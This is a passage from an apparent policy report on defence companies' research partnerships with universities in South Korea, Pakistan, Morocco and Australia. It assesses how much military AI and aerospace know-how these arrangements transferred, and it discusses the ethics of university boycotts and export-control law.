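| Command system | AI adviser for commanders; AI combat system for warships | Prototype (warship system) | None |
| Unmanned submarine navigation | Group of search submarines; very large unmanned submarine | Prototype (a smaller underwater vehicle) | Member of the search submarine consortium |
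| Aircrew training | None evident | None | None |
| Object tracking | Warship system that identifies vessels; automatic mine detection | Prototype | None |

The warship system comes closest to targeting. Hanwha showed a prototype in 2023 and a more developed version in 2025. The software uses data from radars and cameras to identify targets and distinguish hostile vessels from friendly and civilian ones. It also analyses the options for attacking them and corrects the aim of naval guns, according to Naval News' *Hanwha Systems Showcase AI-Powered CMS and Advanced IBS* (2025). Hanwha planned to install it first on South Korea's next destroyer, the KDDX. The company has promoted the system partly as a way to reduce the crew's workload.

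Yang reported in *Hanwha Systems Develops Korea's First Defense AI Advisor* that the government chose Hanwha in 2020 as preferred bidder for a four-year, 15 billion won project on software that analyses the battlefield and helps ground commanders decide what to do.

In August 2026 Hanwha demonstrated a mine-hunting force at the naval base in Busan. Someone typed a request for a search plan into software built on a large language model, and the software proposed routes and tasks. Unmanned boats, a drone and a crewed navy ship then set out, and an underwater vehicle searched the seabed and sent its data to an automatic mine detector. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Unveils Full Lineup of AI-Based Unmanned Maritime Systems* attributes the vehicles to the company's own technology and mentions no university. Walsh had given mine clearance as an example of a good military use of AI, but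 Hanwha's force also included a 30-tonne combat boat.

The strongest reason to doubt the centre's influence is that Hanwha was already working in these fields. Its company profile dates its first autonomous underwater vehicle to 2011–2014, and it began two more underwater projects in 2017, the year before the centre opened. *Hanwha Systems to develop extra-large UUV platform technology* (Kang, 2023) reports that the company won a 25 billion won contract in 2023 to build a very large unmanned submarine by August 2027. With this much experience, Hanwha would probably have tried to build such vehicles without the centre.

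In the clearest later collaboration on unmanned submarines, Hanwha, KAIST and several research institutes joined a 25 billion won programme in 2021 to develop submarines that search in groups, according to Woo's *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Search Autonomous Unmanned Submarine'*. The declared purpose was rescue at sea. The project shows that the partners kept working together on underwater autonomy, but not that they used anything from the 2018 centre.

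### Defence research at KAIST after the boycott

KAIST took on much more defence work in the following years. In 2019 the state chose it to host a Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center for seven years, and two of its professors won a six-year, 3.6 billion won project on groups of unmanned vehicles, according to KAIST. KAIST's *Opening Ceremony of Theatre Defense Research Center* (2020) describes another centre, backed by the government's arms agencies, for research on guidance and control. In 2023 the army moved its own research centre onto the campus. KED Global (2023) called the centre the first South Korean military organisation inside a civilian educational or research institution.

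Hanwha also expanded its presence at KAIST. In 2020 Hanwha Systems agreed to work with KAIST's graduate school of AI on research and training, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. A year later the group promised 10 billion won for a space research centre. In July 2023 Hanwha Aerospace, a sister company of Hanwha Systems, opened the Autonomy Hub at KAIST to help unmanned military vehicles cross rough country without a prior map. The researchers were to work until mid-2026 on recognising terrain, choosing routes and estimating a vehicle's position under jamming, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. This plan is more detailed than any the 2018 centre published, but it likewise reports no results.

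The latest of these centres does work close to targeting. In August 2025 Hanwha Systems, KAIST, the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) and the AI company Funzin opened a centre for AI in electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radar. The centre is in KAI's building at KAIST (Chen, *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center*). The partners want software that detects, analyses and ranks threats in real time (Venture Square, *Pungjin Opens AI-Electromagnetic Warfare Specialized Research Center*). The centre will also train specialists (FUNZIN, 2025).

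The centre opened on 27 August, five days before companies had to register for a state electronic warfare programme worth about 1.78 trillion won. Financial News had reported that Hanwha Systems and KAI would bid together. A centre at a famous university could make a bid look stronger before anyone there had done any research, although neither company is known to have opened it for that reason.

Other universities have similar arrangements. Hanwha Systems set up a joint AI research centre with Korea University in 2019, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems and Korea University Launch Industry-Academic Collaboration*. The missile and electronics company LIG Nex1 opened a signals intelligence centre at Hanyang University in 2023, according to Kim's *LIG Nex1 and Hanyang University Open 'Signal Intelligence Research Center'*. The defence ministry founded its own AI research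 centre in 2024, before it opened the regional hub at Ajou University. Joint research by the armed forces, companies and universities is official policy under South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Innovation 4.0*. Anyone repeating the 2018 boycott on the same principle would have to consider boycotting several of the country's best engineering schools.

### How a domestic partnership matters abroad

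Hanwha Systems itself benefited from a foreign partner. In 1999 the French defence company Thomson-CSF, now Thales, agreed a joint venture with Samsung Electronics, whose defence business became Samsung Thales. The joint venture lasted about 16 years. Hanwha renamed the business Hanwha Thales in 2015 and Hanwha Systems in 2016. In 2017 the company reported its first export of a warship combat system, to the Philippines. It later sold air defence radar to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and fire control systems for tanks to Poland. The French partnership does not fully explain these exports, because the Korean business had been making fire control systems since 1986.

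These exports are military electronics. No public evidence links any of them to AI from KAIST, and the 2017 sale came before the centre opened. South Korea has exported the kind of system that Hanwha is now adding AI to, but there is no confirmed export of the AI version. The Philippines would be an obvious customer, since its navy already uses Hanwha's combat systems.

South Korea's way of selling weapons makes further spread more likely. According to Laird's *South Korea as a Middle Power* (2026), the country had about 2.2 per cent of the global arms trade by 2024 and was among the ten largest exporters. Laird argues that it competes on price, fast delivery and a greater readiness than most rivals to offer technology transfer and local production. In Romania, Hanwha Aerospace aims for local companies to do up to 80 per cent of the work on its armoured vehicles. In Australia, it is building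 129 infantry fighting vehicles in a factory in Victoria. The Bucy report placed complete factories near the top of its ranking.

These factories make vehicles, and workers who assemble a vehicle do not learn to retrain its software. A buyer that wanted more than a finished AI product would have to insist on a software laboratory as well as a factory.

Domestic partnerships also change who controls the knowledge. KAIST and Hanwha need American permission only where their work contains enough controlled American technology. Otherwise the South Korean government decides who may buy the results, and it treats arms exports as a way to strengthen the economy and gain influence. The boycotters warned that despots and terrorists might use autonomous weapons, but they did not ask KAIST to promise anything about Hanwha's customers.

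### Should universities refuse?

Some universities rule out all military research, not just certain weapons. In Germany they do this through civil clauses, which are voluntary commitments to research and teach only for peaceful purposes. The practice goes back to the Technical University of Berlin, which reopened in 1946 after serving the Nazi war effort. Japan's science council made a similar pledge in 1950. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the council reaffirmed it in 2017, two years after the defence ministry began to fund university research directly. A civil clause would have ruled out the Hanwha centre altogether, without any need to define human control.

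Altmann and colleagues argue that science should serve all countries, and that only civil projects can guarantee that everyone may use the results. They also point to German scientists who worked for the state in two world wars without taking responsibility for the consequences. The Japanese council had a more practical objection, which even someone who supports strong armed forces could accept. It thought the defence ministry interfered too much in the research it funded, and wanted more money for civil work that researchers could publish freely.

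Governments are now encouraging civil and military research institutions to work together. In 2024 the German research ministry proposed incentives for such cooperation, and the European Commission called for more research with both civil and military uses. The directors of DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, began a debate on whether to allow military research, and opponents there started a petition. Even where a civil clause keeps a company off campus, the company can still read the university's papers and hire its graduates.

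A second argument for refusing is that researchers can help to build weapons without feeling responsible for them. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied 7,187 documents in which the US defence department invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Suchman had signed the 2018 letter. The three used software to search and group the documents, then read selected ones closely. Many calls for "basic" research also named military uses. One asked for work on laser sensing that could help to aim artillery, and a fellowship for open-ended research required applicants to show that their work was relevant to national security.

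They call this "enlistment" and say it works in both directions. Researchers learn to frame their questions in military terms to win grants, while the department adjusts its plans to what researchers say is possible. The label "basic" then lets researchers avoid hard questions about how their work will be used. They also describe a debate at Carnegie Mellon University, which counted an autonomous military vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university had not attached a weapon to it. KAIST took a similar position on object tracking.

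The study is better evidence of what the department wanted than of what it received, because a call for proposals does not show what the winners discovered or whether a weapon used it. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the contracts would add to their work. They also report that basic and applied research together receive less than a tenth of the department's research and development money, so universities play only a small part in its weapons development.

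The strongest reply to both arguments is national defence. South Korea faces a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour and for decades depended on American weapons. A Korean engineer could reasonably say that refusing would leave the country more dependent on foreign suppliers, and that AI could protect sailors from mines. Germany and Japan adopted their pledges after wars they had started, a history South Korea does not share. The reply is strong for mine-hunting at Busan but weaker for exports. A radar sold to Saudi Arabia protects Seoul only indirectly, by helping to pay for an industry that also arms South Korea.

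Others argue that if KAIST turned away defence companies, the companies could hire its researchers and do the same work in private, with less publication and less public debate. Gordon Brown had defended MIT's Iranian contract in much the same way. The argument is plausible, but there are no good figures on how many researchers would leave. Joint centres may also speed up researchers' move to industry, since companies pay for them partly to train future employees.

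The boycott put pressure on KAIST, which needed foreign visitors and collaborators, but much less on Hanwha, whose main customers are governments. Altmann and colleagues want universities to stay civilian but oppose cutting off scientists for political reasons. They warn that Russian researchers excluded from CERN, the European physics laboratory, may now be more willing to do military work. A long boycott of KAIST would have carried the same risk, because it applied to the whole university, including people with no connection to Hanwha.

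## Turkish and Israeli firms on campuses in Pakistan and Morocco, 2019 to 2026

Unlike Hanwha at KAIST, the arms makers in Islamabad and Rabat were foreign, so in each case one middle power was offering to teach another. The Turkish company employed local engineers at a university in Islamabad, and in 2025 it flew a small aircraft they had designed. The Israeli company signed two agreements with a university in Rabat, but the planned centre does not seem to have opened.

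### A Turkish aircraft maker at NUST

Turkish Aerospace opened its first office in Pakistan in December 2019, in a science park on the campus of the National University of Sciences and Technology (NUST) in Islamabad. The company makes attack helicopters and drones and is developing KAAN, a stealth fighter. Prime Minister Imran Khan visited the office when he opened the park, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense giant TAI opens first office in Pakistan* (2019). NUST has close ties to the armed forces. Its rector when the office opened was a retired lieutenant general, and in 2022 an air vice marshal ran its research and commercialisation.

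Pakistan had also agreed in 2018 to pay the company $1.5 billion for 30 T129 attack helicopters. When the office opened, the company's marketing director, Serdar Demir, mentioned talks on other weapons and promised to look for projects with Pakistani universities. Fifteen NUST students had already spent a month training with the company's engineers in Türkiye.

In February 2020, NUST and Turkish Aerospace Industries signed a memorandum during a visit by President Erdoğan. It covered student and staff exchanges, joint research, and training in intellectual property that would lead to technology transfer, according to The News' *NUST inks MoU with Turkish Aerospace Industries*. Training in intellectual property usually concerns patents and licences, so it would not teach aircraft design. The exchanges and joint research might have done so, but The News reported no budget, numbers or projects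 for either.

The helicopter sale failed because the T129 has an American engine and the United States refused the export licence. A Turkish presidential spokesman eventually admitted the refusal, Herschelman reported in *Turkey admits US blocking of its attack helicopter sale to Pakistan*. In January 2022 Pakistan's military said it had "moved on" and was negotiating with China, according to Quwa, a news site specialising in Pakistan's armed forces. Turkish Aerospace kept the office open, so it probably wanted more from Pakistan than that sale.

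The number of people working at the NUST office is uncertain. In August 2023 a Turkish deputy defence minister, Celal Sami Tüfekçi, said that nearly 200 Pakistani engineers and officials were already helping to develop KAAN. Quwa (2023) thought he was probably referring to the office's staff. If so, the company had built up a large engineering team in less than four years, though Tüfekçi's figure included officials. By February 2025 the company also had an office in NUST's School of Interdisciplinary Engineering and Sciences, according to *Pakistan-Türkiye Collaboration Strengthened* (2025), a government release from the Press Information Department. Even if 200 is too high, the NUST office clearly reached the second stage, staffed.

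The Islamabad office offers Pakistani engineers advanced aircraft work in their own country, which graduates of the Kanpur institute lacked in the 1960s. Brazil had solved the same problem with domestic employers, first an air force research centre and later Embraer. In Islamabad, a foreign employer decides what the engineers work on and presumably owns their designs.

### What IQBAL did in six minutes

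On 14 March 2025, Turkish Aerospace Pakistan flew IQBAL, an unmanned twin-engine jet, for six minutes. The company named it after Pakistan's national poet, Muhammad Iqbal. It is a "dynamically scaled", one-seventh-size version of KAAN, according to Quwa's *Turkish Aerospace Pakistan Test Flies IQBAL Scaled Technology Demonstrator*.

A dynamically scaled model has to move like the full-sized aircraft as well as look like it. Its designers therefore have to match its weight and the way the weight is spread, as well as its shape. At a scale of 1:7, and in air of the same density, the rules are as follows:

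- The model should weigh 1/7³, or 1/343, as much as the aircraft, so a 20-tonne fighter needs a model of about 58 kilograms.
- It should fly at 1/√7 of the aircraft's speed, or about 38 per cent.
- Its resistance to turning should be 1/7⁵, or about 1/17,000, of the aircraft's.
- It then makes the same movements about 2.6 times as fast. If the fighter's nose takes two seconds to bob up and down, the model's takes about three-quarters of a second.

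Engineers can use such a model to find out how a fighter handles at low speed or in a steep climb, and they lose little if it crashes. They cannot use it to study supersonic flight. KAAN is meant to reach Mach 1.8, or 1.8 times the speed of sound, but the matching speed for the model is about Mach 0.7, which is too slow to produce the same shock waves.

The company called the flight autonomous. *Soaring to new heights*, from the International Association of Science Parks (IASP), describes IQBAL as a testbed for flight control algorithms, artificial stability and aerodynamics. Artificial stability means that sensors measure the aircraft's rotation and a computer moves the control surfaces many times a second to stop it from tumbling. Many fighters need this because designers make them unstable on purpose so that they turn faster. "Autonomous" therefore most likely meant that onboard software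 flew the aircraft without a pilot steering it from the ground. The company did not specify whether the software also handled take-off and landing.

This autonomy covers movement, not targeting, and neither the company nor the science park mentioned a camera, a weapon or object-recognition software. Flight control still matters for weapons, since a drone has to stay in the air by itself before it can follow anything, but it is one of the easier functions to obtain. Hobbyists have flown model aircraft with open-source autopilots for more than a decade. The harder part of IQBAL was probably designing a twin-jet model whose weight and controls matched a fighter's.

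Pakistani staff seem to have done that design work. In its announcement, which sequ, a member of an online defence forum, reposted in *Turkey Military News, Reports, Data, etc*, the company credited the design "entirely" to a small team of young engineers at its Pakistani subsidiary, although IQBAL copies the shape of Türkiye's KAAN. The announcement names no professor or university laboratory, so NUST may have contributed only a site and some of its graduates.

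The model's purpose is less clear. The company promised that IQBAL would play a key role in KAAN's development, but engineers usually fly a scale model before the aircraft it represents, and the full-sized KAAN had already flown in February 2024. According to forum member sequ, a Turkish defence magazine had expected the model in 2023, which would have made more sense. Another member guessed that the project was meant to keep the Pakistani office busy and impress local officials. The model may also have been useful for training or for testing changes to later versions of the fighter.

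IQBAL is a prototype and has not led to a Pakistani weapon. It is one of the clearest cases anywhere of a foreign arms company's campus office producing something that flies. The commerce minister who visited the office in February 2025 also visited Pakistan's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, but the government did not mention any project between the centre and the company in its account of the trip.

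### Two routes that bypassed the university

Turkish firms have also worked with Pakistan's state weapons developers and its air force. In August 2021 Turkish Aerospace signed a contract with the state weapons body NESCOM to make parts of its Anka drone in Pakistan and jointly develop the drone further. According to Giovanzanti in *IDEF 2021*, NESCOM will probably also market the Anka to other countries. The Anka can stay in the air for 24 hours and carry cameras and radar. Its main production version can also carry laser-guided bombs and a system that finds and marks their targets.

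The contract covers "some components", which could range from brackets to flight computers. NESCOM would learn precision manufacturing from making brackets, but making flight computers would bring it much closer to the know-how that suppliers usually guard. It could learn still more from joint development, but that is also the easiest promise to postpone. The contract alone places the project at the first stage, "announced".

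The third Turkish route is through Baykar, a private company that makes the TB2 and Akinci armed drones. In August 2023 it agreed to do research at the National Aerospace Science and Technology Park, which the air force had just opened at its Nur Khan base near Islamabad. According to Baykar, the prime minister, the army chief and the air force chief posed with its chairman in front of an Akinci the air force already owned. The company promised to expand both sides' innovation and technology but named no projects, staff or budget.

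Quwa's *What is Baykar Group Doing in Pakistan?* infers that the research unit came with the air force's purchase of the drones, perhaps as an offset. The timing supports this, and so does Boyle and Wolfe's finding that Turkish drone sales come with joint investment unusually often.

| Route | Pakistani partner | What it involved | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Aerospace office | NUST | Local engineers designing and flying a scale model | Prototype |
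| Anka contract | NESCOM | Making some parts and developing the drone together | Announced |
| Baykar research unit | Air force technology park | Unspecified research | Announced |
| Purchase of Baykar drones | Air force | Complete TB2 and Akinci drones | Fielded |

The purchases gave Pakistan the most military capability. An Akinci can carry 1,350 kilograms for up to 24 hours, and Pakistan did not have to learn to design one. But the air force probably depends on Baykar for spare parts and software updates, as other buyers of Turkish drones do.

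The NUST office probably passed on the most design skill, because its engineers built and tested an aircraft themselves. This is the close, repeated contact that the Bucy report described as most effective. But the skill stays with employees of a Turkish company. NESCOM could use what it learned from the Anka directly in Pakistan's own weapons, so the Anka contract could be the most valuable of the three joint projects if the partners did the development as well as the manufacturing.

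Pakistan was still relying on Turkish suppliers in November 2026. The two countries' air forces agreed to work more closely on unmanned systems, electronic warfare and joint training, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan, Turkiye explore expanded defence cooperation in advanced military technologies* (2026). Two days earlier, a Telugu-language Indian newspaper, Andhrajyothy (2026), reported that Pakistan would buy 100,000 small Merküt attack drones from a Turkish company. This is a single report from a country hostile to Pakistan and needs confirmation. If it is right, the order would matter far more on a battlefield than anything the NUST office has made.

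### The centre in Rabat

Morocco and Israel restored relations in December 2020 and signed a military cooperation agreement in November 2021. Their education ministers agreed on student exchanges in February 2021, and in May 2022 the governments signed the first agreement between the two countries' universities and research centres, according to Morocco World News (2024).

The International University of Rabat opened in 2010 as a partnership between the state and private investors. It teaches aerospace engineering and has registered more than 600 patents in Morocco. In November 2022 it signed a partnership agreement with Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned maker of drones, missiles, radars and satellites. The agreement covered applied research and joint projects, according to *Morocco and Israel Sign Aerospace Research Agreement, Boosting Scientific Collaboration*.

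On 22 May 2023, Israel Aerospace Industries and the International University of Rabat (UIR) signed a memorandum to set up a Center of Excellence in Aeronautics and Artificial Intelligence on the university's campus, as Rahhou (2023) reported in *Morocco's UIR, Israel Aerospace Industries Join Forces to Launch Center for Aeronautics*. Morocco's ministers of industry and higher education attended. The centre was to run joint research, bid for grants, train start-ups and offer students internships. Companies would be able to use it as an outside laboratory, according to the Moroccan state news agency MAP.

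The partners described all this as civil aerospace and did not mention weapons or target recognition. The centre might still have done work with military uses, because the same computer vision can inspect an engine for cracks or find a vehicle from a drone. But its stated plans had less to do with targeting than Hanwha's had at KAIST.

Researchers and engineers from both sides also held workshops and presented their work to each other. The partners planned to use the results to improve the centre's "roadmap", so in May 2023 they were still deciding what it would do. In the announcement published by Aviation & Defence Universe (2023), IAI's chairman, Amir Peretz, spoke of the need "to transform a dream into reality".

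There is no good evidence that the centre opened. Neither partner seems to have announced an opening, a director or a project. EUTOPIA's *The International University of Rabat*, a profile with figures for 2024, lists five research centres and mentions joint laboratories with two French research bodies, but nothing with IAI. The profile is weak evidence by itself, since the university might not want to advertise an Israeli arms maker to European partners during the war in Gaza. But a working centre would have needed staff, students and equipment, and there is no public record of any of these. This report therefore classes the centre as only announced, and the workshops are the only exchange of knowledge the partners have reported.

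### What the campus protests changed

The war in Gaza began less than five months after the signing. Moroccan students and staff then campaigned against their universities' ties with Israel, and the universities responded in different ways.

Most of the anger over Moroccan universities' ties with Israel was directed at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, which had agreements with eight Israeli universities. According to a student group there, it suspended its larger exchange programmes in October 2023, citing security and hoping to limit public anger. But in June 2024 it refused to cut its ties, despite a petition signed by more than 1,200 people (The New Arab, *Morocco's Mohammed VI Polytechnic University defies calls from students to cut ties*, 2024). One of its partners was the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose board chair, Michael Federmann, also heads Elbit Systems, Israel's largest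 private arms company. In Tetouan, 600 staff at Abdelmalek Essaadi University asked it to end its agreement with the University of Haifa. By October 2024 a source at the university was denying that it had any contact with Israeli institutions.

The International University of Rabat still had its Israeli agreements in June 2024. That autumn its students formed a pro-Palestinian union, which planned to join a national demonstration on 6 October, according to The New Arab's *Morocco's students rise up against 'academic normalisation' with Israel* (2024). The protesters did not name the planned centre, at least in these reports, and the university did not publicly cancel it.

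It is therefore unclear whether the protests stopped the centre. The war alone could have done so, because Israeli engineers had more urgent work and travel had become riskier. The protests probably made it harder to open the centre publicly, which also makes the lack of an announcement harder to interpret.

Moroccan students had less power over their universities than boycotting foreign academics had over KAIST, because the Moroccan government supported the ties with Israel, as it confirmed in March 2024. A doctoral student at Mohammed VI Polytechnic told The New Arab that many people feared losing scholarships if they protested.

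### What Morocco bought instead

Morocco has bought Israeli weapons without involving a university. In February 2022, before either agreement in Rabat, it ordered IAI's Barak MX air defence system for about $500 million. Deliveries began within about a year and Morocco has now finished deploying it, according to Globes' *Morocco completes deployment of IAI air defense system*. By September 2022 its forces were also flying drones made by BlueBird, an IAI subsidiary, according to Binnie's *Morocco flying BlueBird UAVs*. Morocco has since ordered IAI spy satellites, and it has also bought Israeli howitzers, rockets and fighter radars, according to The Jerusalem Post.

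Israel supplied 11 per cent of Morocco's arms imports in 2020–24 and around 24 per cent in 2021–25, when the United States supplied about 60 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Morocco Becomes Africa's Top Arms Importer Amid Strains With Algeria*. The two periods share four years, so the increase must come mostly from large deliveries in 2025 or from revisions to the data. Morocco became Africa's largest arms importer partly because other countries bought less. Algeria's imports fell by 78 per cent and African states' total imports by 41 per cent, according to SIPRI (2026).

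These purchases gave Morocco weapons but little ability to make them. A planned factory at Benslimane, near Casablanca, could change that. BlueBird intends to make its SpyX loitering munition there. The SpyX can fly for two hours, reach targets 50 kilometres away and carry a warhead of up to 2.5 kilograms.

Reports disagree on how far the factory has progressed. Globes' *IAI unit opens suicide drone production plant in Morocco* relayed a report in 2025 that BlueBird had already inaugurated it. BlueBird had made no official statement about a factory at that point, according to The Jerusalem Post. In November 2025 the company said it had just hosted a Moroccan technical team in Israel to learn how it makes drones, in preparation for a production line that had not yet started (Medias24, 2025). BlueBird's own account is the better guide, so the factory had then been announced but not yet fully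 staffed, and any inauguration can only have been of a building.

BlueBird describes the visit as part of a technology transfer programme, according to Assahifa's *Morocco Moves Closer to Producing Kamikaze Drone*. *Moroccan officers in Israel* reports that the trainees included army officers and that Moroccan executives will run the factory under the supervision of Israeli engineers. Morocco could learn a good deal about assembling and testing drones. Whether it also learns to change the software that helps an operator find and confirm a target depends on what BlueBird agrees to share, which neither side has published.

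IAI and its subsidiary offered Morocco a university centre and a factory, but only the factory has visibly progressed. The most likely reason is that the factory had a customer in Morocco's army, which wanted the SpyX, while nobody had ordered anything that the Rabat centre would produce and no army contract depended on it. The arms trade was also less exposed to protest than the universities were. In January 2026 the Moroccan and Israeli armed forces signed a work plan for the year, and they now want to develop drones, air defence and satellite technology together, according to DW.

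### What the companies and their hosts wanted

Sales partly explain the partnerships in both countries. Turkish Aerospace opened its office while a helicopter deal was pending, and Quwa describes Pakistan's air force as a target customer for KAAN. The company may also offer Pakistan a maintenance centre or a production line as an offset for a future helicopter sale. IAI was competing with Airbus and Thales, Morocco's previous satellite suppliers, and became a major supplier to the country under Peretz, according to Globes' *Morocco becomes huge customer for Israel's defense industry*. A memorandum with a university costs almost nothing, and the ceremony in Rabat brought IAI's chairman together with two Moroccan ministers.

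Turkish Aerospace wanted engineers in Islamabad as well as helicopter sales, which a few marketing staff could have handled without aircraft designers. The company has more than ten technology offices around the world, including one in Malaysia where Turkish and Malaysian engineers work on drones, jet trainers and helicopters, according to Airforce Technology. Türkiye wants Pakistan in the KAAN programme partly to gain more resources and expertise, as Kadidal argues in *Turkey to engage Pakistan over officially joining Kaan project*. In September 2024 Erdoğan urged Pakistan's air force chief to take on more of KAAN's software integration and design. On this evidence, Pakistan has been supplying skill to Türkiye as well as receiving it.

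Pakistan had hoped for more independence. Türkiye invited it to join KAAN from 2016, but it chose to design its own stealth fighter under Project AZM, according to Quwa's *Türkiye Offered Pakistan a Seat on KAAN*. AZM seems to have produced only preliminary designs. By February 2022 the head of Turkish Aerospace, Temel Kotil, was calling KAAN "a Turkish-Pakistani fighter programme" on Pakistani television, and NUST's pro-rector for research said in the same interview that the two countries were collaborating on it, as Giovanzanti (2022) reported. Pakistan had still not officially joined 18 months later, when Tüfekçi promised talks on membership.

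KAAN would also leave Pakistan dependent on the United States. The fighter will use American engines until a Turkish one is ready, around 2033, so the United States could block its sale as it blocked the T129's. Pakistan's air force now appears to prefer a Chinese stealth fighter, which would shift that dependence to China.

Morocco wants its own military industry to reduce its reliance on imports. The SpyX factory serves this aim better than the Rabat centre would have, although Israeli supervision of the factory gives Israel some influence over what Morocco can make.

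The NUST office's value to Pakistan depends on what its engineers do next. They could move to NESCOM or the air force and use their experience on Pakistani drones, but they could also move to Türkiye, or stay and work on a fighter that Pakistan may never buy. Nobody seems to have published figures on where former staff have gone.

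## Company research centres in Australia, Singapore and the UAE, 2017 to 2026

The governments of Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) want foreign arms companies to do research in their countries, and they pay for part of it. All three can afford to buy finished weapons, but they also want people at home who can adapt the software, and a laboratory is one way to train them. Australia has brought the most companies of the three onto its university campuses, and in 2024 it changed its export law to share military technology more easily with the United States and Britain.

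### Lockheed Martin in Adelaide

Lockheed Martin announced its Melbourne laboratory in 2016 and opened it a year later, according to iTnews' *Lockheed expands AI research at Melbourne lab*. In October 2018 it extended the work to the University of Adelaide, as the first "Foundation Partner" of the new Australian Institute for Machine Learning. Lockheed Martin (2018) promised to move a team of its Melbourne researchers to work beside the institute's staff, and to support honours, doctoral and postdoctoral research. The initial three-year partnership was to cover machine reasoning, to help people process information and make decisions, and algorithms for air, sea, land, cyber and space systems. The state government supplied the site, a former hospital that it was turning into an innovation district.

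The plan relied on daily contact between company researchers and students, and Lockheed seems to have continued it. The University of Adelaide has announced Lockheed scholarships, and the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *2023–2025 Research Outcomes and Impact* lists the company as a partner, years after the first term ended.

The best account of what Lockheed received is Gregor Ferguson's *Building for the future*, an article based largely on interviews with the company's staff. Lockheed specifies and funds projects at the institute. In return it has received methods for making swarms of vehicles cooperate, software that merges information from many sources, and automatic target recognition that combines several sensors. Combining sensors helps because a truck under a net may look like a bush to an ordinary camera but stand out to a heat sensor or radar.

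The target recognition work is the clearest Australian example of AI relevant to targeting passing from a university to an arms company. Ferguson lists it among the things the institute has "delivered", which could mean a paper, a program or a field-tested system. The Adelaide partnership is certainly staffed and has probably produced prototypes.

Lockheed is only one of the institute's sponsors. The institute has around 200 staff, and its own report features work on farming, medicine and film. In 2024 it gained three research centres, one in partnership with the Commonwealth Bank, through more than A$40 million of new investment. If Lockheed left, most of these researchers would probably stay, so the institute would be less likely to lose expertise than a centre with a single military sponsor.

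### From a university to a military user

Lockheed's air defence software may have begun on campus and ended in military use. When several aircraft and missiles approach at once, an air battle manager has to decide which fighter or missile battery should deal with each, and how much to hold in reserve. The software recommends an allocation. In 2022 five Lockheed scientists tested it with experienced Australian air force battle managers in an exercise lasting several weeks, according to Lockheed Martin (2022). Ferguson reports that a technology from AIR6500, Australia's project for a new air and missile defence system, was later moving from the laboratory to one of Lockheed's product teams.

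However, the link to a university is weak. In its announcement, Lockheed credited the air force and the government's defence science agency but no university. The laboratory's director, Tony Lindsay, said then that it had been developing such software for five years, so the work began before the Adelaide partnership, though Adelaide's researchers may have improved the software.

FireOPAL, a system for watching satellites and space debris, began at Curtin University in Perth, which ran a camera network called Fireball. A Lockheed engineer, Greg Madsen, saw that the same approach could map satellites quickly. Lockheed wrote the algorithms and based the hardware on an ordinary A$2,000 digital camera. The cameras work at night, when sunlight still reaches objects high above the ground.

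Lockheed runs FireOPAL's sensors and computers at Uralla, in New South Wales, and an American partner company processes the detections further. Ferguson reports that users can receive an alert about a new satellite or an unexpected manoeuvre within 110 seconds. The Australian armed forces, the US Space Force and civilian agencies receive the data. FireOPAL has therefore reached the fielded stage, and in a limited sense it has been exported, since the US Space Force receives its output.

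The system detects and follows objects, as targeting software does, but it is not a weapon and there is no public evidence that anyone uses it to aim anything. The performance figures come from Lockheed, which says the system can observe 97 per cent of catalogued objects, though cloud can block the view from a single site.

FireOPAL began as an Australian camera programme, which the American company Lockheed turned into a military service, so expertise also passed from the middle power to the company. Lockheed's laboratory supplies technology to the whole company, in Australia and abroad, and competes with Lockheed's other laboratories for research money. All 65 of its staff are Australian, so their skills would probably stay in the country if Lockheed closed it, but the designs might not, because Lockheed presumably owns them.

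### Saab and QinetiQ

Newer agreements are much vaguer. Adelaide University calls its 2025 agreement with Saab an "umbrella" under which the two can agree on projects later. Jessica Gallagher, a deputy vice-chancellor, said it would let the university develop a forward plan with Saab, so they had evidently not finished one. Saab had already supported doctoral projects and contributed to government grant applications at the two universities that merged to form Adelaide University. This earlier work counts as staffed, while the programme on autonomy and command systems has only been announced.

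The 2025 memorandum between the British company QinetiQ and the University of Melbourne is also at the announced stage. QinetiQ would give academics access to real problems and data, which universities usually lack. In return, its scientists and engineers would receive specialised training and perhaps university qualifications. The partners also plan scholarships, internships and possibly exchanges with other parts of QinetiQ. If these plans go ahead, knowledge will flow both ways, and students may take some of it to Britain.

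The new export law covers both partnerships, making it easier for QinetiQ to share controlled data with Australians but harder for the university to share it with some of its foreign students.

### What Australia changed in 2024

AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, covers technologies such as AI and hypersonics as well as its better-known plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. To share these technologies more freely, the three governments set up a licence-free environment for defence trade on 1 September 2024. *Export Control Changes* (2024), a guide by the Australian regulator Defence Export Controls, puts the trade that previously needed Australian permits at about A$5 billion a year, under roughly 900 permits.

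To use the scheme, the supplier must register, and the item must not be on a list of exclusions. The recipient must be a citizen, permanent resident, company or government body of one of the three countries, and must receive the item in one of them. If American arms rules cover the item, both sides also need certification from the US government. A laboratory in Adelaide would therefore have to obtain its own certification before Lockheed could use the scheme to send it controlled missile data.

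Australia also tightened its rules for everyone else. Previously, a professor in Adelaide generally needed a permit to email controlled designs abroad, but not to show them to a foreign student in the same room. The new law made showing them without a permit an offence and created two other offences. All three depend on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, which covers military items in Part 1 and items with both civil and military uses in Part 2.

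| Section | Who now needs a permit | Items covered | When no permit is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10A | Anyone who gives a foreign person in Australia access to listed technology | Both parts of the list | The recipient comes from one of 31 approved countries or holds a suitable security clearance |
| 10B | Anyone abroad who passes on listed items that needed a permit to leave Australia | Part 1 and the more sensitive items in Part 2 | Six months or a year has passed, depending on the item, or the supply is made from the United States or Britain |
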